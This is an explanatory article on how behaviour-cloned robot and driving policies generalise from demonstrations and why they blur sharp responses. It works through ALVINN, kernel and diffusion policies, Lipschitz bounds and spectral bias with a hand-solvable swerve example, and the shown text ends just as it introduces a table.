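# How policies cloned from demonstrations generalise, and why they smooth away sharp responses

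## Behaviour cloning and the example used throughout

Behaviour cloning trains a machine to act by copying recorded examples of a task. A person drives a van or guides a robot arm while a computer records the situation and the person's action at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a function that takes a situation as input and returns an action. The method goes back at least to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained small neural networks to steer a van. According to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), large-scale robot control now relies mainly on behaviour cloning and its close relatives.

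Much of the appeal of behaviour cloning is that nobody has to define good performance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is easy to show but hard to specify. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, also cites tasks where learning by trial and error would be unsafe.

The fitted function must return an action in every situation, including the many that nobody demonstrated. Neural networks usually fill these gaps smoothly, which is desirable for most of an ordinary drive. But drivers sometimes swerve, brake hard or abandon one plan for another. In sharp responses like these, the demonstrated action changes a lot over a small change of state or a short time. A smooth fit can make the response late, weak or halfway between two actions, even while the average error on test recordings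 stays low.

### From demonstrations to a policy

At each time step the demonstrator receives an observation and responds with an action. Many papers call the demonstrator "the expert", though it need not be a person. Santana also allows for scripted controllers and previously trained policies. The observation is the information available for the decision, and it may reveal only part of the state, which is the full condition of the vehicle and its surroundings. A demonstration is the record of one complete performance, stored as a sequence of paired observations and actions.

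*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) provides an example from a driving simulator. Each observation covers the last quarter of a second and combines camera images, laser scans, points that mark the lane ahead and data on the vehicle's motion. Each action is three numbers, for throttle, brake and steering, and the system must produce a new action twenty times a second. The simulator's own autopilot provided the demonstrations for the final policy.

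Recorded actions can differ from what the demonstrator did. Kieto also collected drives steered by keyboard, where a key is either up or down, and smoothed these commands before storing them. One part of the smoothing limited steering changes to at most 2.5 units per second on a scale from −1 to 1. A swing from full left to full right therefore takes at least 0.8 seconds in the stored data, however quickly the driver changed keys. A policy that copied these records perfectly would still react more gently than the driver, so it makes sense to check the recordings before attributing the smoothing to the network.

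A policy is a function that maps an observation to an action, or to a distribution over actions. In current work it is nearly always a neural network with a large set of adjustable parameters θ. Behaviour cloning chooses these parameters by supervised learning, the same procedure that trains a network to label photographs. Training repeatedly compares the network's output for an input with the recorded answer and adjusts the parameters to shrink the difference. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats the method as a regression problem, in which engineers collect a dataset, choose a form for the policy and a measure of error, and minimise that error.

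To set this up, they cut the demonstrations into N separate pairs, each consisting of an observation oᵢ and the demonstrated action aᵢ. For actions that are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, the usual measure is the mean squared error:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

Here π(oᵢ; θ) is the action the policy returns for observation oᵢ, and the double bars denote the distance between two actions. If the demonstrator steered at 0.8 and the policy returns 0.5, that pair contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum. Training searches for the θ that minimises J(θ), normally by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts θ slightly in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

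This formula contains no term for the task itself, so a steering error of 0.3 is penalised the same on an empty road as in front of a wall. It also weights every pair equally, so a situation's influence on the policy depends on how many of the recorded moments belong to it. An emergency that lasts half a second accounts for very few of them.

### Held-out error and rollouts

There are two quite different ways to find out how good a cloned policy is.

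The cheaper way is to keep back some of the demonstrations during training and measure how closely the policy predicts the actions in them. With M such pairs, the held-out error is the average distance between predicted and demonstrated actions:

E = (1/M) Σⱼ ‖π(oⱼ; θ) − aⱼ‖

Many authors report the average of the squared distance instead. They also differ in how they choose the held-out pairs. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) describes a random split, with 80% for training and 20% for validation. Kieto trained on roughly the first 70% of each recording and tested on the rest. On that test, the released driving policy's steering differed from the demonstrated steering by 0.013 on average, on the scale from −1 to 1. This figure measures error at new moments on familiar routes, and the report uses it only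 to diagnose the fit, not as evidence that the policy can drive.

The other way is a rollout, a run in which the policy acts and meets the consequences of its own actions. In symbols, the run unfolds as

o₀ → π(o₀) → o₁ → π(o₁) → o₂ → …

where each new observation depends on the action just before it. In a held-out test, by contrast, the observations come from the demonstrator's run and stay the same whatever the policy predicts. During a rollout small errors can lead to states unlike those demonstrated and grow there, which is known as compounding error. At twenty decisions a second, one minute of driving gives them 1,200 opportunities.

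### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Pomerleau's road-following network, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered a converted Chevrolet van called the Navlab. It was a very early example of the limits of demonstration data.

The first version had no human demonstrator. Pomerleau explains in *ALVINN* that software drew 1,200 artificial road scenes and supplied the correct answer for each, which was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. On new artificial scenes, the network chose a curve close to the correct one about 90% of the time. Driving the real van, it followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

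Pomerleau wanted to train the network on a person's driving instead of artificial scenes, but he warned in the same paper that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. The network would also need examples of how to return to the road centre after a mistake.

Pomerleau then built the system that learned from a driver. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network with only five hidden units and thirty output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove at about four miles per hour while the network trained on the current camera image and the driver's current steering direction. Five minutes of driving were enough to train it. As expected, the recordings contained hardly any views from near the edge of the road, and hardly any of the steering that would bring the van back, because a competent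 driver keeps to the middle. When driving alone, the network would sometimes stray from the centre and need that steering.

Pomerleau used software to create the missing views. It shifted each camera image sideways in steps of 0.25 metres, seven to the left and seven to the right, producing 14 extra images of the road as it would look from up to 1.75 metres off the driver's line. Each extra image also needed a steering direction. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives the rule for a version of the method that also rotated the images. The correct direction was the one that would take the displaced van to the point the driver had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead. The recoveries in ALVINN's training data were therefore calculated from geometry, without any record of how the driver would have steered back or how sharply.

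A second problem relates more closely to sharp responses. A long straight stretch of road filled the training set with nearly identical images, and the network could lose what it had learned about curves and steer straight everywhere. Pomerleau kept a store of 200 road scenes to preserve some variety. In one version, he made room for new scenes mainly by discarding those the network already handled best.

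Both problems persist in current datasets. Park and Levine suggest that human demonstrations are typically distributed very narrowly, and built their benchmark of simulated robot tasks to reproduce this property. Kieto balanced the recordings to include left turns, right turns and straight crossings, but straight driving still makes up 89% of the training examples because even a recording of a turn consists mostly of the approach and the exit. Kieto also dropped examples whose steering direction was too mixed to classify, which removed some of the entries into turns. The policy recovered from large deviations in some runs, but Kieto did not test this systematically and makes no general claim.

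ALVINN also had a network that Pomerleau trained on laser rangefinder images to swerve around obstacles and to go straight when the way was clear. He combined it with a road-following network, which controlled the van unless the obstacle network gave a sharp steering command. The strength of the command therefore mattered as much as its direction, because if the obstacle network had steered to the correct side too gently, the road-following network would have kept control.

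### The swerve example

All the worked calculations from here on use a much simpler swerve, an invented problem small enough to solve by hand. A vehicle approaches a single obstacle and must pass it on one side or the other. Only the obstacle's sideways offset x relative to the vehicle varies, so x is both the state and the observation.

| Element | Definition |
|---|---|
| Offset x | Between −1 and 1; positive when the obstacle lies to the right |
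| Action u | +1 steers left at full rate and raises x; −1 steers right at full rate and lowers x |
| Motion | x changes by 0.01u per step |
| Demonstrator | u = +1 when x is at least 0; u = −1 otherwise |
| Length of a run | The vehicle reaches the obstacle after 15 steps |
| Safe pass | An offset of at least 0.1 on either side at that point |
| Held-out decisions | Offsets uniform on [−1, 1] |
| Starting offsets for rollouts | Uniform on [−1, 1] |

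The signs follow from the vehicle's point of view. When it steers left, the obstacle ends up further to its right, so x increases. The demonstrator therefore always steers away from the obstacle at full rate.

This works from every starting point. In 15 steps at full rate the offset changes by 0.15, so a run that starts at x = 0.02 ends at 0.17 and a run that starts at −0.02 ends at −0.17. The worst start is the centre, x = 0, which leads to 0.15, but ten steps at full rate would have been enough for a safe pass from there. A vehicle that never steered would fail only when it started with an offset smaller than 0.1 in either direction, which happens in one run out of ten.

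"Uniform" means that every offset in the range is equally likely. This is a generous simplification for the held-out decisions. The demonstrator moves away from the centre at once, so real recordings of its runs would contain fewer offsets near zero.

The demonstrator's rule always gives the same action for a given offset, but its switch at zero makes it hard to copy. *Shared Control Based on Extended Lipschitz Analysis With Application to Human-Superlimb Collaboration* (2023) notes that a robot may struggle to learn the correct policy when two very similar observations require very different actions. Here, offsets of −0.001 and 0.001 are almost the same observation but require opposite actions.

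The Lipschitz constant measures how abrupt a policy can be. It is the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input:

L = sup |π(x) − π(x′)| / |x − x′|, over all pairs with x ≠ x′

where "sup" stands for the smallest number that none of the ratios exceeds. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, use this constant to limit how far an error in the observation can alter a policy's action. For the demonstrator in the swerve example, the offsets −0.001 and 0.001 give a ratio of 2/0.002 = 1,000. Offsets ten times closer together give 10,000, and so on without limit, so the demonstrator has no finite Lipschitz constant.

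The cloned policy in the calculations does have one. Its form is a stipulation and does not come from a training run:

- u = 20x when |x| is at most 0.05
- u = +1 when x is above 0.05
- u = −1 when x is below −0.05

Its Lipschitz constant is 20, the slope of the middle piece. Between offsets of −0.05 and 0.05, a range called the transition band, the action changes gradually from full right to full left, whereas the demonstrator switches instantly. At every other offset, the action is the same as the demonstrator's.

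## What a trained network does between and beyond the demonstrated states

The clone in the swerve example switches gradually because the example defines it that way, but a trained network's outputs in a gap between demonstrated states depend on how it fits the demonstrations on either side. It may blend the neighbouring actions or reproduce one of them.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation means predicting between the training states, and extrapolation means predicting beyond them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines "between" using the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new point lies inside the hull or on its edge, and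 as extrapolation otherwise.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead define extrapolation as predicting outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of states that could turn up in the training data.

These definitions can disagree where it matters most, at the switch in the swerve example. Suppose the demonstrations cover offsets from −1 to −0.05 and from 0.05 to 1, with nothing in the gap. On a line, the convex hull runs from the smallest value to the largest, so an offset of zero counts as interpolation under the convex-hull definition. But zero lies outside the support, so it counts as extrapolation under Xu and colleagues' definition. Real recordings would come close to this case because they contain few offsets near zero. A policy that "only interpolates" may therefore still not handle the switch correctly.

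### Straight lines across a gap

Many policy networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input x and one layer of units, the network computes

f(x) = c + Σₖ wₖ max(0, bₖx + dₖ)

where training sets the numbers c, wₖ, bₖ and dₖ. Each unit contributes a flat line on one side of some point and a sloping line on the other. The sum is a chain of straight pieces that can bend only where a unit switches on.

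Take the two demonstrations at the edges of the gap, u = −1 at x = −0.05 and u = +1 at x = 0.05. If no bend falls between them, one straight piece has to join them, with a slope of 2/0.1 = 20. This is the clone from the swerve example, and two units are enough to build it:

π(x) = −1 + 20 max(0, x + 0.05) − 20 max(0, x − 0.05)

When x is below −0.05, both units are off and the output is −1. In the gap between −0.05 and 0.05, the first unit adds 20(x + 0.05), so the output is 20x. Above 0.05, the second unit cancels the first unit's slope, and the output stays at +1.

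A larger network could fit the demonstrations equally well by staying at −1 until just below zero and then climbing to +1 within a thousandth of a unit. In practice, training tends to produce simpler shapes. Xu and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which trained networks converged to piecewise linear functions with few pieces. Spectral bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to fit slowly varying parts of a function first, also makes such an abrupt change less likely.

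### Predictions as weighted combinations of recorded actions

Kernel methods make the blending explicit. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two states, and the simplest kernel policy is a weighted average of the recorded actions:

π(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) aᵢ, with wᵢ(x) proportional to exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2h²)

Here aᵢ is the action recorded at state xᵢ. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and the bandwidth h controls how quickly a demonstration loses influence with distance.

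At x = 0, halfway between the two demonstrations, both distances are 0.05. Each action gets a weight of ½ whatever the bandwidth, so the prediction is ½(−1) + ½(+1) = 0. The vehicle drives straight at the obstacle, which neither demonstration did. At x = 0.02 the bandwidth matters:

| Policy at x = 0.02 | Weight on the action +1 | Resulting action |
|---|---|---|
| Straight piece between the samples | 0.70 | 0.40 |
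| Kernel average, h = 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Kernel average, h = 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Nearest demonstration only | 1 | 1 |

With a very small bandwidth, the policy returns the action from the most similar recorded state. This retrieval keeps the response strong, but it can put the switch in the wrong place. It matches the demonstrator at x = 0.02 only because the two recordings happen to be equally far from the true switch. If they were at −0.02 and 0.08 instead, the policy would switch at 0.03. A vehicle starting at 0.02 would then steer right at full rate and finish at −0.13, passing safely but on the opposite side from the demonstrator.

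The kernel view also applies to neural networks under idealised conditions, which real networks meet only approximately. Xu and colleagues rely on a known result about the neural tangent kernel. If a network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random parameters and trains in infinitesimally small steps, training it is equivalent to kernel regression with a kernel that the architecture determines. Like the simple average, kernel regression combines the training actions, but its weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. Its predictions can therefore leave the range of the recorded actions, which the simple average never does.

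In *Training-Free Imitation Learning with Closed-Form Diffusion Policies*, Mishra and Manchester (2026) demonstrated that kernel averaging can control robots without a neural network. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and removes noise step by step until an action remains. A trained network normally computes these steps, but Mishra and Manchester calculate them from the stored demonstrations. They give more weight to recorded actions that came from similar observations and to those close to the partly denoised action. Closeness to the partly denoised action matters more as the noise falls.

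On Square, a simulated nut-fitting task, this policy succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 14% for a nearest-neighbour policy and 89% to 93% for trained diffusion policies. On Transport, a task for two robot arms, it succeeded in 59% of runs and the nearest-neighbour policy in 1%. On a can-moving task it succeeded in only 29%, possibly because the can's starting positions varied more widely. Mishra and Manchester say the policy does well where it does because weighted averages of robot actions are often reasonable actions themselves. This is true when the neighbouring actions are similar, but not at x = 0 in the swerve example, where averaging cancels two opposite actions.

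### Past the edge of the data

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output eventually follows a straight line in any direction away from the origin. Xu and colleagues studied how soon that line begins. They trained networks on various nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin. The coefficient of determination (R², where 1 is a perfect fit) was above 0.99 in every case. For two-layer networks under the idealised conditions above, they also proved that the slope approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t from the origin.

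As a result, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well, but only if the training data covered every direction. When one input was always positive or never changed in the training data, the predictions went wrong. Driving demonstrations recorded at a single speed would have the same weakness if speed were one of the inputs, since they don't show how steering should change with speed.

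In the swerve example, straight-line continuation is harmless as long as the demonstrations include the flat stretches, because the policy then returns +1 at x = 1.2, as the demonstrator would. If the demonstrations stopped at −0.05 and 0.05, the sloping piece would continue and the policy would return 4 at x = 0.2, which is four times the full steering rate, although a limiter on the steering would hide this error.

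The problem is much worse when the switch lies outside the data. Suppose the obstacle lies to the right in every demonstration, at offsets from 0.2 to 1. The recorded action is then always +1, so a policy that continues this constant steers left everywhere. From x = −0.1 it ends at 0.05, too close to the obstacle, whereas the demonstrator would have ended at −0.25. Fitting the recordings more accurately would not help, because they contain no evidence of a switch.

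### What "between" means for camera images

A policy that uses a camera receives thousands of numbers at each step, and in so many dimensions new observations almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training observations. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point is almost certain to lie outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. For d = 100 that is about 11 trillion points, though this figure is only a guide because the theorem describes the limit of large d.

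*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that this happens because high-dimensional volume concentrates near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius holds 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, of the volume, compared with 5% on a line. Nearly every new point is therefore close to the surface, where the hull of a finite sample is unlikely to reach.

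The chance that a new camera image lies inside the convex hull of the demonstrated ones depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. A road scene varies in only a few ways, such as the position of the road and the light, so its images should form a thin surface within the full space. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether such structure helps, using artificial data along a one-dimensional curve, and found that it did not make new points more likely to fall inside the hull. A circle, for example, is a one-dimensional curve, yet any new point on it lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier points.

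New images can fall outside the hull of the training images even when each image is represented by learned features, the numbers a network computes from it to do its task. Balestriero and colleagues tested a standard image network that produces 512 features. When they kept ten randomly chosen features, 90% to 95% of the test images fell within the hull, depending on the dataset. With thirty features, only 0% to 14% did. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that image classification requires significant, though limited, extrapolation in a space of 64 features.

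A new state is between two demonstrations if its learned features resemble those of both and the policy could plausibly draw on either. The comparison uses learned features because distances between raw images have little to do with driving. A shadow can change thousands of pixels without changing the correct steering, while a small sideways shift of an obstacle can reverse it. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether a point lies inside the convex hull of the training data is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. Their evidence comes from image classification, but the geometry applies to any policy with camera input.

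### Diffusion policies as lookup tables

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) claims that diffusion policies trained on small datasets hardly blend actions. It argues that the policy instead finds the training image closest to the current one in its feature space and replays the action sequence recorded there. Typical diffusion policies have over 100 million parameters and learn from only 50 to 200 demonstrations, so they have ample capacity to memorise them.

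To test this, He and colleagues trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, one for each cup position. The positions were evenly spaced across the workspace, except for an empty square in the middle. They then placed the cup between the training positions, moved it slowly through the empty square, and took it out of the fixed camera's view. They also added distracting objects and replaced one camera's view with pictures of a cat and a dog.

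Their similarity score compares the policy's output with the training sequences:

S = 1 − (distance from the output to the closest training sequence) / (distance between the closest and second-closest training sequences)

An exact replay scores 1, and an output halfway between the two sequences scores 0.5. If the two sequences are 10 centimetres apart on average and the output is 1 centimetre from the closer one, the score is 0.9.

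The scores were close to 1 throughout. When the cup was between training positions, the policy's output closely matched the training sequence for one of the four nearest positions. When shown the cat or dog picture, the policy still produced a training sequence, and it generally responded to unfamiliar images with the same one or two sequences.

He and colleagues then built an explicit lookup table. A small network encodes the camera images and the gripper's pose, and the policy replays the recorded actions paired with the most similar stored code. If even the best match is poor, the system flags the situation as unfamiliar.

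| Policy | Completed grasps at training positions | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 100% | about 2.65 s |
| Lookup with learned features | 100% | about 0.009 s |
| Lookup on raw pixels | 63.3% | about 0.09 s |

The learned lookup also needed far less memory, 45.5 megabytes against 5.3 gigabytes.

These results are good evidence of replay in one task with sparse data, but He and colleagues acknowledge that they do not extend easily to larger datasets. With only one demonstration per position, there were also few similar examples to blend. In a separate experiment with points along simple two-dimensional outlines, He and colleagues found that diffusion models could fill small gaps where the training points were locally dense. Mishra and Manchester describe the same pattern in their kernel policy, which memorises in sparse regions and smooths where there are several similar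 observations.

In Mishra and Manchester's tests, nearest-neighbour lookup succeeded 14% of the time on Square, which also suggests that replay alone is often not enough. But some of that failure may come from a poor measure of similarity, since better features raised the cup lookup from 63.3% to 100%.

Replay is useful for sharp responses because it reproduces a retrieved swerve at full strength, but it also reproduces wrongly retrieved actions at full strength. The similarity score measures only how closely the policy copies a stored sequence, so a decisive but useless grasp can score 1.

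### Networks tied to stored examples

Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, combine retrieval with an ordinary network. They select a subset of the demonstrations as "memories" and restrict how far the policy's output can move away from them. For a state x at distance d from its nearest memory, the policy is

π(x) = e^(−λd) a + (1 − e^(−λd)) L σ(f(x))

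where a is the action stored in that memory, f is the neural network and σ squeezes its output into the range from −1 to 1. The constant L is the largest permitted action. At a memory, d is zero and the policy returns the stored action exactly. Further away the network gains influence, at a rate set by λ. With λ = 0 the policy is a pure lookup, and as λ grows without limit it becomes an ordinary network.

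In the swerve example, suppose the memories are at −0.05 and 0.05, with L = 1 and λ = 10. At x = 0.02 the nearest memory is 0.03 away, and its stored action of +1 has a weight of e^(−0.3) = 0.74. The policy's action is therefore at least 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, even if the network outputs its minimum of −1. At x = 0 the nearest memory changes from the left one to the right one. Both have a weight of e^(−0.5) = 0.61 there, so the stored part of the output jumps from −0.61 to +0.61. The policy therefore jumps by about 1.2, compared with the demonstrator's 2, even though the network inside it is continuous. As with pure retrieval, the jump is midway between the memories, wherever the demonstrator switches.

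This preserved jump is a by-product of the design. Sridhar and colleagues wanted to prevent large errors away from the training data, and they justify the restriction by arguing that experts do not make sudden unbounded jumps in their actions. They measured reward on each task and did not check whether the method preserves sharp responses.

On that measure, adding memories improved simple networks, transformers and diffusion policies in the final version of *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, which covers ten tasks in robot manipulation and simulated driving. On a driving task, the best variant beat the nearest competitor by 27%. The best results came from using about 10% to 20% of the data as memories. With more, performance declined towards that of a plain nearest-neighbour policy, so staying as close as possible to the recordings was not the best strategy.

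### Continuing a demonstrated trajectory

Nearest-neighbour methods usually leave a mismatch, because the robot's current situation differs a little from every stored one. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (Adang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Behavior Predictive Control, a method meant to correct for this mismatch. It stores short windows of demonstrations, each containing a run of observations and actions and the actions that came next. It retrieves several windows that resemble the robot's recent history, finds a weighted combination that reconstructs this history, and applies the same weights to the actions that followed.

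The weights sum to 1 but can be negative, which lets the method reach states outside the convex hull of the retrieved windows. In the swerve example, ignore the history and use only the two demonstrations at −0.05 and 0.05. To reconstruct x = 0.02, the weights must be 0.3 and 0.7:

0.3(−0.05) + 0.7(0.05) = 0.02
0.3(−1) + 0.7(+1) = 0.4

The straight piece of a ReLU network gives this same action. Reconstructing x = 0.1, which lies outside the two demonstrations, requires weights of −0.5 and 1.5, and the action becomes 2, twice the full steering rate. The actual method penalises large weights, which limits such overshoots but makes the reconstruction less exact.

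Adang and colleagues also derive an error bound that increases with the mismatch in the history, the distance to the retrieved windows and the size of the weights. The bound assumes that the demonstrator's action changes smoothly with the history, with a limit on how quickly its slope can vary. The swerve demonstrator has no such limit at the switch at x = 0, so the bound does not apply there.

Behavior Predictive Control is not entirely "training-free", since it still fits a measure of similarity and a small correction to the predicted action. Fitting these took 30 to 120 seconds on the robot-arm tasks, compared with 20 hours to adapt π0.5, a large pretrained robot policy. The two performed similarly on two tasks, with 36 successes against 39 and 38 against 40, out of 40 trials each. On a third task, which required moving a bag from one plate to the other, Behavior Predictive Control succeeded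 34 times and π0.5 only 8, mainly because a single view of the bag in mid-air does not show which plate it came from.

In simulation, Behavior Predictive Control averaged 73%, just below π0.5 at 77%. Replacing the reconstruction with a plain average of neighbours lowered its score to 63%, and removing the fitted correction lowered it to 42%. The reconstruction helps, but much of the performance comes from the fitted correction. Results varied widely between tasks, with a low of 12%.

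### Diffusion models between training conditions

*Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?* (Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues, 2025) studies how diffusion models behave as the condition changes. A policy's condition is the observation, while an image generator's might be a text prompt. The paper's measure, Schedule Deviation, compares a model's denoising process with an ideal one.

For a given condition, they first draw many outputs from the model. Adding increasing amounts of noise to these outputs produces a series of distributions, from the original outputs to pure noise, and an ideal denoiser would follow this series backwards. At each noise level s, they calculate how fast the model would change the distribution and how fast the ideal denoiser would. Schedule Deviation adds up the differences over all possible outputs y:

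SD(s) = ∫ |∂p_model/∂s − ∂p_ideal/∂s| dy

The total deviation integrates this over all noise levels and is zero if the model denoises its own outputs perfectly. The reference is the model's own output, so a low value does not mean that the outputs resemble the training data.

The deviation appeared in all three settings tested: handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and paths through a maze from different starting points. Larger models reduced it slightly, with diminishing gains, and more training data sometimes increased it. The deviation was also a good predictor of disagreement between two standard ways of sampling from a diffusion model, which in theory should give the same distribution.

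Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the deviation to smoothing across conditions. They assume that the model fits its training conditions exactly and otherwise changes as smoothly as possible. With two training conditions at z = 0 and z = 1, they prove that the denoising velocity in between is a simple blend:

v(y, z) = (1 − z) v(y, 0) + z v(y, 1)

A small trained network behaved much like this blend on artificial data. But the theorem depends on the smoothness assumption and does not prove that every large diffusion policy works this way.

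In the swerve example, let the training conditions be the offsets −0.05 and 0.05, with the single actions −1 and +1. The ideal velocity towards a single action a is c₁(s)a + c₂(s)y, where c₁ and c₂ depend only on the noise level. At x = 0 the formula weights the two velocities equally, so the terms with −1 and +1 cancel, leaving the ideal velocity towards the action 0. The diffusion policy therefore drives straight at the obstacle every time, as the kernel average does. Its Schedule Deviation is also zero, because its velocity is ideal for the action 0, even though that action is wrong. Deviation arises when the outputs at the two conditions have different shapes, for instance one cluster at one condition and two at the other.

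Without extra smoothing of the actions, Mishra and Manchester's formula instead returns either −1 or +1 at x = 0, each half of the time. At x = 0.02 with h = 0.05, it returns +1 in 69% of samples and −1 in the rest. The average is still 0.38, but every action has magnitude 1. The results differ because Mishra and Manchester blend the probabilities of the recorded actions, while the smooth model of Pfrommer and colleagues blends the velocities that lead to them.

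The replays in the cup experiment are closer to Mishra and Manchester's prediction, possibly because the cup policy's image features placed each new view close to a single demonstration, leaving little to blend. Neither He and colleagues nor Pfrommer and colleagues tested this explanation.

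## How a sharp demonstrated response becomes a gradual one

A cloned policy can respond gradually where the demonstrator responded sharply, even when the demonstrations cover the states around the switch. A network's output changes continuously with its input, and gradient training fits slow variations before fast ones. Sharp changes also make up very little of the data, and a policy may rely on its own past actions instead of what it currently observes. Software that smooths a robot's motion can also blur a switch that the network predicted correctly. These causes often occur together, but they need different remedies.

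### The narrowest possible transition

Suppose a policy with Lipschitz constant L has to change its action by an amount J. Let x₁ be the last state where it returns the old action and x₂ the first where it returns the new one. By the definition of L,

J = |π(x₂) − π(x₁)| ≤ L |x₂ − x₁|, so |x₂ − x₁| ≥ J/L

The transition band is therefore at least J/L wide. In the swerve example, the action changes by J = 2 and the clone has L = 20, so the band must be at least 2/20 = 0.1 wide. The clone's band, from −0.05 to 0.05, is exactly that wide because its slope is 20 all the way across. If the slope varied within the band, the band would have to be wider.

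*Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025), which deals with networks that copy an optimising controller, points out that feed-forward networks with the usual activation functions always have a finite Lipschitz constant. This limits how steeply their output can change with the input. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (2021), Florence, Lynch and colleagues trained ReLU networks by mean squared error on functions with jumps, and the networks took every value between the samples on either side of each jump.

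The weights determine how large L can become. Wu and colleagues bound it by multiplying the norms of the layers. A layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one of its units. For the two-unit network that reproduces the clone, the norms are 1 and 40, so the bound is 40, twice the true value. A band only 0.001 wide needs L = 2,000, which a five-layer network could in principle reach with a norm of about 4.6 in each layer. Continuity alone therefore does little to limit how sharp a response can be, unless engineers deliberately cap L, as Wu and colleagues do. They acknowledge that a capped policy may fail to match the demonstrator, although this did not seem to reduce performance much on their simulated tasks. In the swerve example, a cap of 5 would make the band at least 0.4 wide.

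The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network has weights that bring it as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded range, including very steep ramps. But training may not find those weights, so the theorem is less reassuring here than it is sometimes taken to be.

*Neural feedback approximation for stochastic control with degenerate diffusions* (2026) contains a similar result for control problems. For any tolerance, some policy with a finite Lipschitz constant performs within that tolerance of the optimum, but the constant may have to grow without limit as the tolerance shrinks. The swerve example works the same way. A continuous policy that steers right at negative offsets and left at positive ones must steer straight at some offset in between, and a vehicle that starts there hits the obstacle. A steeper band narrows the range of starting offsets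 that fail, but no finite slope eliminates it.

### Slow variations come first in training

The term "spectral bias" comes from Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 cycles across the input range, and tracked how much of each wave the network had reproduced. The network reproduced the slower waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest, so it was not simply correcting the largest errors first.

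Rahaman and colleagues connect this order with the Lipschitz constant. Fast waves require steep slopes, which require large weights, and gradient descent can enlarge the weights only gradually. The researchers also found that fast waves deteriorated much more than slow ones after small random changes to a trained network's weights.

The neural tangent kernel, the idealised account of very wide networks from the previous section, gives the order a precise form. Let e be the list of training errors, meaning the predicted action minus the demonstrated action at each training state. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of all the predictions with respect to all the parameters. The gradient of half the summed squared error is Gᵀe, so a step of gradient descent moves the parameters by −ηGᵀe, where η is the learning rate. The predictions then move by G times this amount:

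de/dt = −ηKe, with K = GGᵀ

Each entry of K measures how much a parameter change that alters the prediction at one state also alters the prediction at another. In the idealised account, K stays fixed throughout training.

K also has eigenvectors, patterns of error that it rescales without changing their shape. For the pattern v_q the scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ_q, so Kv_q = λ_q v_q. If we write the error as a sum of these patterns with coefficients c_q, the equation splits into separate ones:

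dc_q/dt = −ηλ_q c_q, so c_q(t) = c_q(0) e^(−ηλ_q t)

Every pattern therefore decays exponentially at its own rate, and patterns with small eigenvalues decay slowly. *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) derives this result in the same way, and *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that the training of sufficiently wide networks separates into such patterns.

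### The rounded edge of a step

To apply this to the swerve example, we need the eigenvalues. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, calculated them for a two-layer ReLU network with its inputs on a circle. When the inputs are evenly spread, the patterns are sine and cosine waves that complete q cycles around the circle. For odd q from 3 upwards, the eigenvalue is proportional to 1/q². For q = 1, it is about 2.2 times the value this rule gives.

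The offsets from −1 to 1 form a circle if we join the two ends. This adds a second switch at the join, which we can ignore. The demonstrator's rule then has the Fourier series

u(x) = (4/π) [sin(πx) + (1/3) sin(3πx) + (1/5) sin(5πx) + …]

The sharp response contains only odd waves, and their strength falls off as 1/q. In the table, one unit of training time is the time the first wave takes to lose 99% of its error.

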